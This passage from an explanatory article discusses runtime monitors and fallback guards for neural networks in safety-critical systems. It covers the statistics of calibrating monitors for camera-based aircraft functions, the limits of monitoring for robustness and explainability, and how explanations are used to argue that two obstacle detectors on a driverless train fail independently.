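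The same paper proves a limit on the probability of missing a camera failure, provided that conditions stay the same. But guaranteeing a probability below one in 1,000 requires at least 1,000 recorded failures. If the camera system fails on one flight in 100, collecting them takes about 100,000 flights. A model that fails less often needs even more flights to calibrate its monitor.

### What stays with the main model

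Dividing the requirements helps most with verifiability, because a proof about a simple guard can replace a proof about a large network. It helps less with robustness. A guard can keep the system safe when a disturbance causes the network to make an error, but the system loses its main function each time the guard intervenes. An attacker who can reliably trigger the guard's alarms can keep the system out of service.

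Calibration can also remain a requirement on the network. The monitor in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance* checks whether the runway points the network finds are consistent with one another, given the network's uncertainty estimate for each point. Overstated uncertainty makes a real inconsistency look normal, so the monitor misses it, while understated uncertainty causes false alarms. Monitors that trigger on large prediction sets likewise need a network that produces small sets on ordinary inputs.

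No other component can make the main model's explanations faithful. A rule-based monitor can report exactly why it rejected an output, and a simple fallback can be fully understandable, but neither explains an output that the monitor accepted. In the example with 5.9 per cent alarms, the opaque network produces the other 94.1 per cent of outputs, including all the undetected errors, which an accident investigator most needs to understand. A second, interpretable model that usually gives the same answers does not solve this, because it may reach them by a different process.

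Some monitoring schemes make faithful explanations more important. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) proposes flagging an input as an attack if its explanatory heatmap resembles those of earlier attacked images more than those of clean ones. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses explanations to justify multiplying the error rates of two obstacle detectors on a driverless freight train. The detectors have separate cameras, processors and power supplies, and a statistical test checks whether the pixels one relies on are related to those the other relies on. If the explanations highlight the wrong pixels, the detectors can pass this test and still make the same mistakes.
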